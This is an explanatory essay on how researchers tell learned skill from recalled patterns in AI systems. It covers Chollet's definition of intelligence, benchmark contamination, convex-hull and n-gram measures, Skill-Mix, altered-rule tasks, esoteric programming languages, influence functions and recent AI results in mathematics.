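# Learning new skills or repeating known patterns: how novelty is measured in machine intelligence

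## What separates a learned skill from a recalled pattern

Researchers mostly test artificial intelligence by giving a system a set of tasks and counting how many it completes. The score measures skill, meaning how well the system performs a given task, regardless of how it came to do so. One system may work out a solution after receiving the task, while another with the same score may recall one from training data that included the task or a very similar one. Success by recall gives little reason to expect success on unfamiliar tasks.

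Chess is the standard illustration. Nobody is born knowing the game, so a person who plays it well must have learned it, using a general ability that would have served for many other things. Strong play is therefore a sign that a person is a capable learner, but it isn't a sign that a program is. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, searched through possible moves with methods that its engineers had built for chess. Many researchers in the 1970s had expected that a machine would need to plan, evaluate and learn as it played, because psychologists knew that human players do. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) points out that playing chess well doesn't require these abilities, even though people use them to play. Deep Blue's builders learned how to make a chess player, but neither the program nor the knowledge carried over to much beyond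 similar board games.

François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, concluded from such cases that developers can "buy" skill in two ways. They can write their own understanding of the task into the system as prior knowledge (relevant information the system holds before it starts the task), or they can supply ever more training data (the text, images, problems and practice tasks from which they build a model). As an example of the second way, he described a lookup table that finds the stored situation most similar to each new one and returns the response recorded for it. With enough recorded situations, such a table could master any video game. OpenAI Five, a system that plays the team game Dota 2, practised for the equivalent of 45,000 years and beat top players. When OpenAI opened it to the public, players well below champion level found reliable ways to beat it within days.

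Chollet reserves the word intelligence for the efficiency with which a system gains skill at new tasks, and he also gives this definition in mathematical form. Definitions like this face an old complaint, which the writer Pamela McCorduck made when she observed that whenever a machine did something clever, critics declared that it was not thinking. Chollet replies that the complaint confuses a process with its product. The engineers who wrote a chess program used intelligence to write it, but the finished program is no more intelligent than the paper a proof is written on. This is a good answer for Deep Blue, but it implies that no score on a single task that developers know in advance can show intelligence, however hard the task is.

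### Fetching a solution and composing one

In *Francois Chollet — Why the biggest AI models can't solve simple puzzles*, a 2024 podcast interview, the host, Dwarkesh Patel, tested the distinction on a school arithmetic problem. A class has 30 students. One-fifth are twelve years old, one-third are thirteen and one-tenth are eleven. How many are another age? The language models of the time answered about 95% of such problems correctly. Patel thought that this had to involve reasoning. Chollet said it depended on which of two meanings of "reasoning" one used.

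A solver may have memorized a template for taking a total, subtracting stated fractions of it, and reporting what is left. The solver recognizes the problem, fills in 30, one-fifth, one-third and one-tenth, and gets 30 − 6 − 10 − 3 = 11. Chollet was willing to let people call this reasoning. A solver without the template, who knows only what a fraction of a number is and what subtraction does, has to combine these into a procedure on the spot to reach the same answer. Chollet considers composing a solution this way far harder than retrieving one.

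One way to tell a learned skill from a recalled pattern is to change a detail of the problem without making it harder. Chollet's example was the Caesar cipher, which encodes a message by shifting every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. According to Chollet, the models of 2024 could handle shifts of three or five, which are common in examples on the internet, but failed at nine. The rule is no more complicated for nine than for three, so a failure there suggests that a model has stored particular cases rather than the rule. Success at nine is inconclusive, because the model may have composed a method or may have stored a general template with a blank for the number.

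Patel's main objection was that people also learn by drill. Children practice algebra for years and nobody says they merely memorized it, but people do say that of a model that solves the same problems. Chollet conceded much of this. He said that a person adding two numbers is running a program memorized at school, and that chess at the highest level is mostly memorization. He added that even mathematicians draw on the structure of earlier proofs as they search for the next step, and that composing anything requires stored parts. In his words, people are "never really doing pure pattern matching or pure reasoning". But he maintained that people can carry on when they run out of stored templates.

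*How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds* (2026) presents records of paid volunteers who spoke their thoughts aloud while playing unfamiliar games. Within a single session, the players used what they already knew, explored, and revised their understanding. It therefore makes little sense to attribute learned skill to people and recalled patterns to machines. The distinction has to be applied to a particular piece of work, by asking how much of the solution the solver already had and how much it put together.

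Even that question can lack a clear answer, because some templates are more general than others. "Subtract the stated fractions" is a template, and so is "break the problem into parts and solve each part". A solver who applies the broader one will look much like one who is composing. Patel raised this point too, asking why a larger model with more general patterns was not simply becoming more intelligent. Chollet agreed that fetching and composing lie on a spectrum, but he thought the models of 2024 were "very much limited to fetching". He has since revised that view. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) grants that newer systems can adapt to tasks somewhat removed from what they know, provided that their training covered the wider field.

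### Where a language model's patterns come from

A language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. In pre-training, the model predicts the next word fragment in a stretch of text, and software then adjusts the weights to make the correct fragment slightly more probable. After trillions of such adjustments, the weights hold facts, turns of phrase and short procedures, but they cannot hold everything word for word. Chollet told Patel that this limited capacity pushes a model towards reusable pieces, because expressing a new pattern in terms of old ones saves space.

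Developers then refine the model in a stage usually called post-training, which heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026* describes. It commonly includes supervised fine-tuning, in which the model is trained on worked examples of good answers, and reinforcement learning, in which the model produces its own answers, a rule scores them, and training strengthens whatever led to the better ones.

A reasoning model works through a problem before it answers. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities Risks and Safeguards* describes such models as generating and comparing several outcomes before they settle on one. Most of them write out intermediate steps, often at great length, and Chollet and Knoop's team suggest reading those steps as a program in ordinary language that the model writes for that problem. Google's Gemini 3 Pro solved one grid puzzle with 96 tokens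 (word fragments) of reasoning, while Gemini 3 Deep Think, a version that reasons for longer, used 138,000 on the same puzzle. The additional text gives a model room to try an idea, check it and drop it, but it doesn't prove that the puzzle required composing a solution, since 96 tokens were enough to solve it.

Reasoning of this sort is one form of test-time adaptation, which is the search, reasoning or further training that a system does on a task after receiving it. Further training most resembles ordinary learning. A language model's weights normally stay fixed while people use it, but a developer can let them keep changing in response to the few examples that come with a new problem. CompressARC, a small network by Isaac Liao and Albert Gu, does all of its training this way. It starts from random weights, trains on a single puzzle for about twenty minutes, and produces one answer. Chollet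 and colleagues report that it solves 20% of the evaluation puzzles in ARC-AGI-1, a benchmark (a fixed set of test tasks) in which every puzzle follows a different rule. Because the network had no earlier training data to recall, its successes came from the puzzle itself and whatever its designers had built into the network.

For most systems, recall is harder to rule out because of contamination, which is the presence of a benchmark's tasks, or very similar ones, in the training data. Developers can search for exact copies and delete them, but reworded equivalents are much harder to find. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched the public training data of the model Olmo 3 and found at least one equivalent for every problem in MBPP, a benchmark of short programming exercises. One exercise asks for a function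 that flattens a nested list. The training data contained another program for the same job, but its wording and variable names were different, so a search for matching strings would miss it.

A model does not necessarily recall a task that appeared in its training data. Kocyigit and Yildirim (2026), in *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination*, inserted five copies of test items early in a training run of 25 billion tokens. Scores on those items jumped, but the advantage then shrank, in some cases almost to nothing by the end of the run. They still recommend checking again after post-training, partly because the larger models in their study memorized more during supervised fine-tuning.

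Benchmark makers usually keep a private test set, a collection of tasks withheld from developers and the public so that nobody can train on them. To test a commercial model, they normally have to send the tasks to the company's servers, so the foundation behind the ARC-AGI benchmarks keeps a "semi-private" set for that purpose and a separate, fully private set for its competition. But if the hidden tasks are of the same kind as the published ones, a developer can still generate millions of similar tasks and train on those.

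Chollet and Knoop's team suspect that something like this has happened, by accident or by design. Their test prompt for Gemini 3 Deep Think gave the puzzle grids as numbers and mentioned neither the benchmark nor any colours. The model's reasoning still referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, the colours the benchmark uses for those numbers. ARC data was evidently well represented in the model's training, but the team could not determine how much this raised the score.

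### Algorithmic complexity

Several attempts to measure novelty are based on algorithmic complexity, a mathematical measure of the length of the shortest program that produces a given string or behaviour.

01010101010101010101010101010101

01101000111010110010111000010110

The instruction "print 01 sixteen times" produces the regular string. The irregular one looks like the record of 32 coin tosses, and if it has no hidden pattern, the shortest way to produce it is to write it out in full. A million digits of the regular string need only a slightly longer instruction, while a million coin tosses need about a million digits. The exact length of the shortest program depends on the programming language, but only up to a fixed amount. No general procedure can find the shortest program for every string, so researchers have to estimate its length.

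A stored list of answers and a rule for working them out are both programs, but of very different lengths. A table of every sum of two whole numbers below 100 has 10,000 entries and doesn't cover 100 + 1, while the school method of carrying digits takes a few lines and works for numbers of any size. Chollet told Patel that among the programs that fit a set of examples, the shortest tends to generalize best, a principle known as minimum description length. He used it to explain grokking, in which a network memorizes its training examples and, after much more training, begins to get unseen ones right. He described this as "memorization plus regularization", where regularization is a pressure towards simplicity. When Patel asked whether that was just generalization, Chollet agreed that it led to generalization. On this account, compressing a memorized table enough can produce a learned rule.

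Program length can also be a rough test of whether two tasks are really different. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a benchmark of games without instructions, treats two games as probably too similar if one program could solve both while being at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined. This test is lenient because a program that solves both games can never be shorter than the shortest solution to either. If the separate solutions are already as short as possible, only games with essentially the same solution will fail.

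### Novel to whom?

A task can be new to a machine but familiar to the people who built it. Chollet therefore separates two kinds of generalization, by which he means the ability to handle situations that differ from earlier ones. System-centric generalization is success in situations that the system itself has not encountered. Engineers ordinarily check this when they train an image classifier on some photographs and test it on others. Developer-aware generalization is success in situations that neither the system nor its developers had encountered. This standard is stricter because it counts the developers' knowledge as part of the system's.

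The difference between a learned skill and a recalled pattern is easy to see in programs that take intelligence tests. In the 1960s Thomas Evans wrote ANALOGY, which solved geometric puzzles from such tests. A particular set of drawings might be new to the program, but Evans already knew the type of puzzle and had coded a method for solving it. In Chollet's view, the developers of such programs are the ones solving the test. CompressARC is a less obvious case. Its network starts with random weights and so has no experience of puzzles, which puts its system-centric generalization beyond dispute. But its designers knew the puzzle format well and built the network for it.

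The same standard can apply to people if evolution is treated as the developer. Humans today handle many situations that none of their ancestors faced, and Chollet counts this as developer-aware generalization.

This standard is difficult to apply to language models because it assumes that developers know what they have put into their system, and nobody has read the trillions of words in a modern training set. A company can sincerely believe that a task is new to its model and be wrong, as the colour code suggests. Other people's knowledge can also enter through the harness, the software around a model that controls what it sees, remembers and can use while it works. If someone who has studied a benchmark builds good advice about it into the harness, the model's score will partly reflect that person's intelligence. *ARC-AGI-3* therefore planned to keep specially prepared systems off its official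 leaderboard.

### Degrees of generalization

Generalization also varies in how far it reaches, and Chollet distinguishes four degrees.

A program that plays tic-tac-toe from a complete list of positions never loses, but it does not generalize, because it faces no uncertainty. The game has fewer than 6,000 legal positions, and the program stores a correct reply to each, so no opponent can make a move that is new to the program or its author.

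Local generalization, or robustness, is the ability to handle new examples of a known kind after training on a dense sample of that kind. For example, a classifier trained on many labelled photographs of cats and dogs generalizes locally when it correctly labels a new photograph of a cat. The exact arrangement of pixels is new, but in every respect that matters the photograph falls within the range of the training photographs.

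Spiesberger's team produced something close to this degree on purpose. They trained Olmo 3 on copies or rewordings of half the problems in MuSR, a benchmark of reasoning about short stories. Accuracy rose by about 20 percentage points on that half and by about as much on the unseen half, but it did not rise on a related set of detective puzzles. Spiesberger and colleagues call this shallow generalization, because the gain extends to new problems only within the benchmark. The detective puzzles are weaker evidence of this limit than they seem, because Olmo 3 scored close to chance on them and may have found them too hard to show any benefit. The gain on unseen MuSR problems does not depend on that comparison. It falls between the two categories at the start of this section, because the model had not stored those answers but may have learned little that was useful elsewhere.

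Broad generalization, or flexibility, is the ability to handle a whole category of tasks and surroundings, including situations that the system's creators could not have foreseen. A common example is a test attributed to Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, in which a robot must make a cup of coffee in a kitchen it has never entered, with unfamiliar cupboards, equipment and obstacles. Whether this tests flexibility depends on the robot's training. If a company had trained it on recordings of a hundred thousand kitchens, a new kitchen might differ little from those it had already seen, as a new cat photograph does for the classifier, and success would count as local generalization. The degree of generalization depends on how much the task differs from the system's previous experience, which an observer cannot measure from the result alone.

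Extreme generalization is the ability to handle new tasks that share only abstract features with earlier ones, across an open-ended range of fields. Solving a wholly new kind of puzzle would count, at least the first time anyone sets it. In 2019 Chollet knew of no examples of extreme generalization outside biology, and he doubted that even the most advanced AI systems had achieved broad generalization.

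Machines have since moved a long way up this scale. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that in 2026 the model scored 62.7% on hidden games that came without stated rules or goals, and 99.9% with a harness that preserved its reasoning from one move to the next. It devised its own shorthand for the mechanics of each game. These results are strong evidence of broad generalization, but they don't establish extreme generalization, because all the games share one format and have fixed rules and definite endings, limits that ARC Prize points out. Also, once the makers of a new kind of puzzle publish examples, developers can generate and train on many more, so a task that required extreme generalization from the first system to attempt it may require only local generalization from a later one.

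## Measuring how far a task lies from the training data

Judging how far a system has generalized requires a measure of the distance between a new task and the system's training data. For images, researchers have treated distance almost literally, measuring where a new picture lies relative to the training pictures. For language models, they have compared wording, counted combinations of known parts, changed one rule of a familiar task, and traced answers back to particular training documents. These measures can give conflicting results for the same task.

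### Inside or outside the region of known examples

A greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels is a list of 784 brightness values, which can serve as the coordinates of a point in 784-dimensional space. A training set is then a cloud of points. The convex hull of the cloud is the smallest region without dents or holes that contains every point. In two dimensions, it is the shape a rubber band takes around a set of pins. A new point lies inside the hull if it equals a weighted average of the training points, with no negative weights and a total weight of one. By the usual definition, a model interpolates when it handles a point inside the hull and extrapolates when it handles one outside.

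*Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021) showed that interpolation in this sense almost never happens with data of more than about 100 dimensions. This finding counts against people who dismiss neural networks as doing "mere interpolation" and expect a network to do well between its examples and badly beyond them.

The argument starts from a theorem about points scattered evenly through a ball in *d* dimensions. As *d* grows, the chance that a new point lands inside the convex hull of *N* earlier ones approaches 1 if *N* is larger than 2^(d/2)/d, and 0 if *N* is smaller. That threshold is about 11 trillion examples for 100 dimensions and about 6 × 10^27 for 200. It is so high because a ball in many dimensions has nearly all its volume close to the surface. The outermost 5% of the radius holds about 10% of the area of a disc but 99.4%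 of the volume of a 100-dimensional ball. A new point therefore almost always lies near the edge, with too few training points beyond it to enclose it. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) had already given this reason for holding that generalization in such spaces requires extrapolation.

Balestriero's team also tested real images, which may not fill space evenly. They used a trained network to turn each picture into 512 numbers, picked some of those numbers at random, and checked how many test pictures fell inside the hull of the training pictures. For ImageNet, which has about a million training images, 90% fell inside when they used 10 numbers, 26% with 20, and 1% with 30. Having data that vary in only one underlying respect, such as the angle of a turning object, doesn't help either, because the curve they trace can bend through many dimensions. The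 number of examples needed depends on the smallest flat space that contains the whole curve.

Taken strictly, then, the claim that networks merely interpolate is false for almost every modern network, including ones that nobody would call creative. Balestriero and colleagues conclude that a point's position relative to the hull does not indicate whether a model will handle it. For example, a new photograph of a cat lies outside the hull of a million others, although recognizing it takes only local generalization. A pixel-by-pixel average of a cat and a truck from the training set lies inside by definition, although it looks like nothing in that set. Hulls also enclose very little when there are fewer examples than dimensions, as with three points in a thousand-dimensional space, which enclose only a flat triangle. *Modeling Generalization in Machine Learning* (2020) points out that the test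 cannot distinguish between new points in such cases, because almost all of them count as outside.

A point can lie only slightly outside the hull, so these results don't show that networks extrapolate far from their data. *Over-parameterization* (2022), which also places test images outside the hull, calls the extent of extrapolation "significant yet limited". Most people who speak of mere interpolation probably mean, more loosely, that a model handles only cases close to ones it has seen. The theorem doesn't refute that claim, but the claim needs a good definition of "close", which distance between pixels or coordinates doesn't provide.

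### Shared wording

The simplest way to compare a model's output with its training text is to measure the share of the output's n-grams, or runs of *n* consecutive words, that also occur in the training text. Suppose the training text contains "the cat sat on the mat" and the model writes "the cat sat on the chair". Three of the output's four three-word runs occur in the training sentence, so the overlap is 75%. For runs of five words it is 50%, and for the full six words it is zero.

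The result therefore depends heavily on *n*, much as a convex hull test depends on the number of dimensions. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10^20 different runs of five words, while a training text of ten trillion words can contain at most 10^13 of them. Most of the possible runs are nonsense, but the number of sensible ones also grows quickly with length, and nearly any run of twenty or thirty words that a person or a machine writes is new. A long match is more informative, because if fifty words of an answer agree with a training document, the model has almost certainly copied them, unless both are quoting a third text.

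The absence of a match proves much less. An n-gram search would have missed the reworded nested-list exercise in Olmo 3's training data, and Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) note in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* that reworded questions can still raise a model's score. The opposite error, mistaking calculation for copying, is common in arithmetic. The line "3 × 7 = 21" must occur in many documents, and a model that calculates the answer produces the same characters as one that copies it.

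### Known parts in new combinations

A passage can also be new even if everything in it is familiar. *Skill-Mix* (Yu, Kaur and colleagues, 2023) tests whether a model can write such passages. It uses 101 language skills, each with a Wikipedia entry or listing, such as metaphor, red herring and modus ponens (the inference from "if P then Q" and "P" to "Q"). It also uses 100 fairly rare topics, such as duelling. The model receives *k* random skills and one random topic, and must write a short text on the topic that displays all the skills in at most *k* − 1 sentences. At least one sentence must therefore display more than one skill. With four skills, the researchers themselves took more than seven minutes on average to write a text.

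A list of 1,000 skills contains about 41 billion sets of four and 8 trillion sets of five. No training text could illustrate more than a fraction of the larger sets, so a model that succeeds on randomly chosen ones must usually be combining the skills itself.

For the list that Yu's team used, counting alone isn't enough. In the strictest version of the test they dropped the 17 most common skills. The remaining 84 give about 31 million sets of five, or 3.1 billion assignments once each set is paired with each topic. Their estimate for the training text, based on a public collection called RedPajama, was up to 50 billion sentences, which could in principle cover every assignment many times over. So they added an estimate of rarity. On average a skill turns up in at most 1.44% of sentences and a topic in at most 0.22%. If skills and topics occur independently of one another, the expected number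 of training passages that show five given skills on a given topic is

0.0144^5 × 0.0022 × 50,000,000,000 ≈ 0.07.

At most about 7% of assignments have any example in the training text. GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, got full marks on 12%. Even if it succeeded on every assignment that had an example, about 5 of those 12 percentage points must come from combinations that were not in the training text. With six skills, the expected number of examples per assignment falls to 0.001, but GPT-4 still got full marks on 8%, so nearly all of those successes were new combinations. No other model in the test gave similar evidence.

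The result for five skills is fragile because the calculation raises the frequency of a skill to the fifth power, so a frequency only 12% higher would eliminate the surplus. The result for six skills is more robust, since the frequency would have to double. The assumption that skills occur independently is a bigger worry. Yu and colleagues could check it only for pairs of skills, and a writer who uses one rhetorical device may well use several, which would make real combinations more common than the formula predicts. GPT-4 was also scored on the best of three attempts at each assignment, and it graded its own work, although the researchers checked samples by hand.

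Even if the calculation holds, it shows only that a combination is new, and new combinations can be trivial. Nobody has written most possible shopping lists of thirty items, and writing one takes no ingenuity. Skill-Mix is harder because the parts have to fit together in a sensible text, but the count of combinations doesn't measure that difficulty. A model can also learn the test's format. In preliminary trials, training on sample answers raised scores somewhat, so the team published only a tenth of the skills and topics.

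### A familiar task with one rule changed

Another approach is to take a task that a model does well, change one of its rules, and see whether the model's score drops. *Reasoning or Reciting?* (Wu, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) did this with eleven tasks, including addition.

Ordinary addition uses base ten, where 27 + 62 = 89. Base nine has only the digits 0 to 8, and the number nine is written 10. The method of addition is the same, except that one carries at nine instead of ten. To add 27 and 62 in base nine, 7 + 2 is nine, so one writes 0 and carries 1. Then 2 + 6 + 1 is nine again, so the answer is 100. GPT-4 got all of 1,000 two-digit sums right in base ten, but only 23.4% in base nine. When the prompt told it to think step by step, it scored 98.2% in base ten and 38.6% in base nine. In a separate check, it named the next number in base nine correctly 90% of the time, so it hadn't simply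 misunderstood the instruction.

GPT-4 did better in base eight (82.3%) and base sixteen (63.0%) than in base eleven (38.4%), although eleven is closer to ten. Programmers use bases eight and sixteen, so these presumably appear far more often in the training text. A single worked example raised the step-by-step score in base eight from 60.2% to 97.3%, and sixteen examples raised the score in base nine to 88.4%. GPT-4 had evidently learned much of the method but did not apply it reliably without examples. Conditions that made the ordinary version of a task easier or harder usually had the same effect on the altered version, and Wu and colleagues concluded that reasoning and reciting lie on a continuum.

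The altered task may also simply be harder. Sums in base nine have more digits on average, and base eleven needs an extra digit symbol. People would slow down as well. One way to address this is to look at which wrong answers a model gives. *MatheMagic* (2025), which tests arithmetic under changed rules, counts how often a model returns the answer that would be right under the ordinary rules, as 89 would be in the example above. A model that merely finds the task harder should make all sorts of mistakes, while one that returns 89 has applied the ordinary rules. Weaker models kept giving such answers even after many examples of the new rule, and the strongest in the test still sometimes did.

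Papers use the word "counterfactual" in at least three ways. Wu's team apply it to these tasks, but *Executable Counterfactuals* (2025) objects that a change of base only gives the solver a new rule to apply. In a true counterfactual, it argues, the solver must first infer some hidden fact from what happened and then work out what would have happened otherwise. On school word problems, GPT-4o scored 93.1% when it only had to apply a change and 68.6% when it had to infer something first. *The Illusion of What If* (2026) uses the word for open-ended questions about how a change would ripple through the world. The best model there, GPT-5.5, scored 64.6, but that score isn't evidence of how well it would add in base nine.

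#### The cipher again

The Caesar cipher, Chollet's example of such a change, was used as a test before he cited it. *Embers of Autoregression* (2023) explains why some shifts are much more familiar than others. Online forums use a shift of 13 to hide spoilers and puzzle hints, so it is common on the web, while a shift of 12 has no such use.

By 2024 the gap in accuracy between common and rare cipher shifts had shrunk but not closed. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, tested o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. When the hidden message was likely English text, o1 decoded the common and rare shifts about equally well. When the message was an unlikely string of words, it did worse on the rare shift, 12. It also wrote far more reasoning for the rare shift, even where its accuracy was the same. This suggests that the amount of reasoning could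 be used to measure distance from the training data when accuracy is near its maximum. Accuracy on ciphers also depended heavily on how likely the message was, rising from 47% for the least likely messages to 92% for the most likely.

*Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (2025) reproduces one of GPT-4o's mistakes on the Caesar cipher. The model had to decode "udnler coptzh" with a shift of 3. It described the method correctly but answered "ranker zlmqwe". The second word is right, but the first should have been "rakibo". The model instead wrote an English word that starts with the same two letters. A shift of 3 is among the most common, so the rule was familiar and only the answer was unfamiliar. Asking how far "the Caesar cipher" lies from the training data is therefore too coarse, because the rule, the particular shift and the message can each be near or far.

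#### Unfamiliar programming languages

A more severe version of the test, given to recent models, keeps the problems the same but changes the whole programming language. For *EsoLang-Bench*, Sharma and Chopra (2026) wrote 80 programming problems, from adding two numbers to finding the longest increasing subsequence. The best models solve all of them in Python. The researchers also asked for solutions in five languages that people invented largely as jokes or puzzles. A Brainfuck program is written with eight symbols that move along a strip of memory and change its contents. A Shakespeare program reads as the dialogue of a play. Because companies don't publish their training data, the researchers estimated how familiar the models were with each language by counting projects on GitHub, a code-sharing site. It listed 684,596 projects under Python, 2,028 under Brainfuck and 11 under Shakespeare.

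With only the documentation and a prompt, nearly all the models' scores fell to a few percent or zero. Three worked examples raised scores by an average of 0.8 percentage points. The best result in any of the languages was 11.2%, reached after rounds of feedback from running the code. On their own, these results look like strong evidence that the models had learned Python rather than programming in general, although an obvious objection is that Brainfuck is very hard for anyone to write, however much of it they have seen.

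The results on the same problems were very different when models could work as a programmer would. In *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*, Sharma, Thorat and Chopra (2026) gave models files that persisted from one problem to the next and let them run code without limit. Across four of the languages, GPT-5.4 averaged 99.7% and Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 86.9%. Both models tended to write Python programs that generated Brainfuck instead of writing it directly, although nothing in the prompt suggested this. On one early problem, Opus wrote 1,884 bytes of Brainfuck by hand and failed. It then wrote a Python program that generated 24,500 bytes of Brainfuck, which passed every test.

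GPT-5.4's scores on Brainfuck, taken from both papers, show how much depends on the working conditions:

| What GPT-5.4 could do | Problems solved, out of 80 |
|---|---|
| Read the documentation and answer once | 2 |
| Revise up to five times after seeing the program run | 5 |
| Test freely, but write Brainfuck directly | 29 |
| Test freely and generate Brainfuck from Python | 79 |

The model is the same in every row. The last step turns an unfamiliar task into a familiar one. This is sensible, and a human programmer might try it too, but it makes the distance from the training data hard to state. The Python solutions were probably close to things the model had seen. During the session, it had to work out how to translate them, which required understanding Brainfuck well enough to build a working translator.

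Implementing the generator strategy was harder than thinking of it. When Sharma and colleagues described the strategy in words to Claude Sonnet 4.6, a weaker model, it solved 12 Brainfuck problems, the same number as without the description. When they gave it a small library of working Python helpers that contained no solutions, it solved 64. Claude Haiku 4.5, which is weaker still, went from 4 to 7.

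Rarity is also a poor guide to difficulty. Whitespace, a language written entirely in spaces, tabs and line breaks, has 125 projects on GitHub, compared with 2,028 for Brainfuck. Yet four of the six models scored above 88% in Whitespace, and Haiku scored 81%, up from 5% in Brainfuck. If only distance from the training data mattered, scores would be lower in Whitespace than in Brainfuck.

### Tracing an answer to its sources

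All the measures so far compare a task with the training data from outside. One can also ask which training documents a model actually drew on. The direct method would be to remove a document, train the model again and see whether its answer changed, but nobody can afford to do that for millions of documents. Influence functions estimate the result without retraining. If *x* is a document, the estimate is

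influence of *x* = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(x, θ).

Here θ stands for the model's weights, and *f* is a quantity that rises with the probability the model assigns to its own answer. The last term, ∇L(x, θ), is the direction of weight change that raises the model's error on the document. Training on the document moves the weights the opposite way, hence the minus sign. H⁻¹ corrects for how sharply the training error rises in each direction, since the weights move more easily in some directions than in others. The first term converts the resulting shift in the weights into a change in *f*. A large positive influence means that giving the document more emphasis in training would have made the answer more likely.

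Ruis's team computed this for two models from the company Cohere, with 7 billion and 35 billion weights, over 5 million documents from their training data. They used 40 factual questions, such as the height of the tallest mountain, and 40 that needed short calculations, such as (7 − 4) × 7. For each question they looked at the 500 most influential documents, the top 0.01%. Those documents contained the answer for 55% of the factual questions with the smaller model and 30% with the larger one. They almost never contained the answers to the calculations, even when those answers appeared elsewhere among the 5 million. A text-overlap search would have found those answers and wrongly indicated that the models relied on them.

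The documents that mattered for the calculations often showed how to do them. For questions about the slope of a line, formulas or code for computing a slope appeared repeatedly in the most influential 0.002% of documents. A document that helped with one slope question also tended to help with others that used different numbers, whereas the models mostly relied on different documents for different factual questions. Ruis and colleagues call this strategy "unlike retrieval" because the models had learned procedures rather than answers.

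That wording gives the models too much credit under Chollet's distinction between fetching and composing. A model that applies a stored procedure for slopes to new numbers is filling in a template, as in the school problem about the ages in a class. The experiment rules out a stored list of answers, but it can't distinguish a model that fetches a whole procedure from one that assembles it out of smaller pieces. The questions were also easy, chosen because the models already answered at least 80% of similar questions correctly.

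The team searched a sample of 5 million documents, or about 2.5 billion tokens. This is a small fraction of what such models train on, so they may have missed the most influential document. The calculation also ignores some of the weights and relies on several approximations. To test the estimates, the team removed the documents with the most influence from a smaller set of training data and trained again. Accuracy fell significantly more than when they removed the same number of documents at random, so the estimates do identify documents that affect accuracy.

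### New results and new methods in mathematics

Open problems in mathematics seem to avoid most of these difficulties, because a model can't recall a proof that nobody has written. But some problems listed as open already have a published proof, which a model that solves them may have read. Quanta Magazine (2026) describes a website where the mathematician Thomas Bloom collects problems posed by Paul Erdős. Between the start of 2024 and August 2025, 111 of them changed from "open" to "solved", some only because somebody had found a proof published years before.

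That can't be true of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the zeros of a function that encodes the prime numbers. It was among the most closely watched problems in mathematics for a century and a half, and a published proof would not have escaped notice. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof that he had found with the company's model Claude. He released it only as 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step (Maier, 2026, *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*). The Lean and Mathlib communities, which maintain the language and its library of mathematics, have since verified the proof (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*).

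So the result is new beyond reasonable doubt, but the verification doesn't show whether the method is new. Lean checks that each step follows from earlier ones. It doesn't check whether a mathematician has used that kind of step before, or used it for this purpose. A proof could settle an open question using only known techniques in an order nobody had tried, much as a Skill-Mix answer combines known skills. Because there are so many techniques and proofs can be long, finding the right order may be the hardest part.

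Normally, other mathematicians would read the proof and identify what was new in it. TechSpot called this one unreadable to humans in the headline of *Math's biggest open problem may have fallen to AI* (2026). Even a readable version might not show how much credit the model deserves, because Alpöge worked on the proof with Claude and anything new in the method may be partly his.

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted by Mowshowitz, points out that people had named the Riemann hypothesis for decades as the result to watch for, so nobody picked it because a machine had managed it. This makes it harder to dismiss the success as luck or as a problem that happened to suit machines, and so do other results. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, one of several results covered in Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility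 that AI might eclipse them*.

Results like these are strong evidence that AI systems do more than repeat what they have read. A list of solved problems, however, doesn't show whether the solutions rearranged known techniques or needed a new idea. A disproof may require only a counterexample, which a long enough search can sometimes find without much theory. But a search through examples could not have proved the Riemann hypothesis, because it makes a claim about infinitely many zeros.

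Mathematicians still have to judge what existing measures of novelty miss. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* describes a collection of unsolved problems for testing AI and sorts them into tiers of significance by asking mathematicians. Significance isn't the same as novelty of method, but a similar panel could judge which steps of a proof an expert would have thought to try. That would come close to measuring what Chollet calls generalization difficulty, the part of a solution that cannot be derived from one that sufficed in training. Mathematicians have also always judged one another's work more slowly, by whether its techniques solve problems they were not designed for. If a technique in the Riemann proof does, people will name it and teach it, and few will doubt that it was new.

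## Intelligence defined as efficiency in acquiring skills

Generalization difficulty is one of three quantities in Chollet's 2019 formal definition of intelligence. The other two are priors, the relevant information a system starts with, and experience, the information it takes in while learning. Under this definition, a system is intelligent to the extent that it becomes skilled at tasks of high generalization difficulty while using few priors and little experience. Chollet expressed all three quantities as ratios of program lengths, but nobody can calculate them exactly, and critics doubt that the mathematics adds much to the idea.

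### Tasks, systems and skill programs

A task consists of one procedure that generates situations and another that scores responses to them. In chess, for example, each position on the board is a situation. The scoring procedure also returns feedback, which may reveal all or part of the score. The task keeps a record of its state because a response can affect the situations that follow.

In Chollet's scheme, an intelligent system produces a skill program, and that program responds to situations. During training, the system updates itself after each round of feedback and produces a new skill program. Chollet calls the full sequence of situations, responses and feedback the curriculum. After training, the last skill program is tested on a new series of situations without the system's involvement, and its score is its skill. With CompressARC, the small network that trains on a single puzzle,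 the training procedure is the intelligent system and the trained network is the skill program.

This arrangement follows Chollet's distinction between a process and its product by attributing skill to the skill program and intelligence to whatever produced it. The division is less natural for a person, or for a language model that reasons through a task, because the learner also performs the task. Chollet therefore treats a skill program as a snapshot of what a learner can do on one task at one moment, including any ability to adapt within that task.

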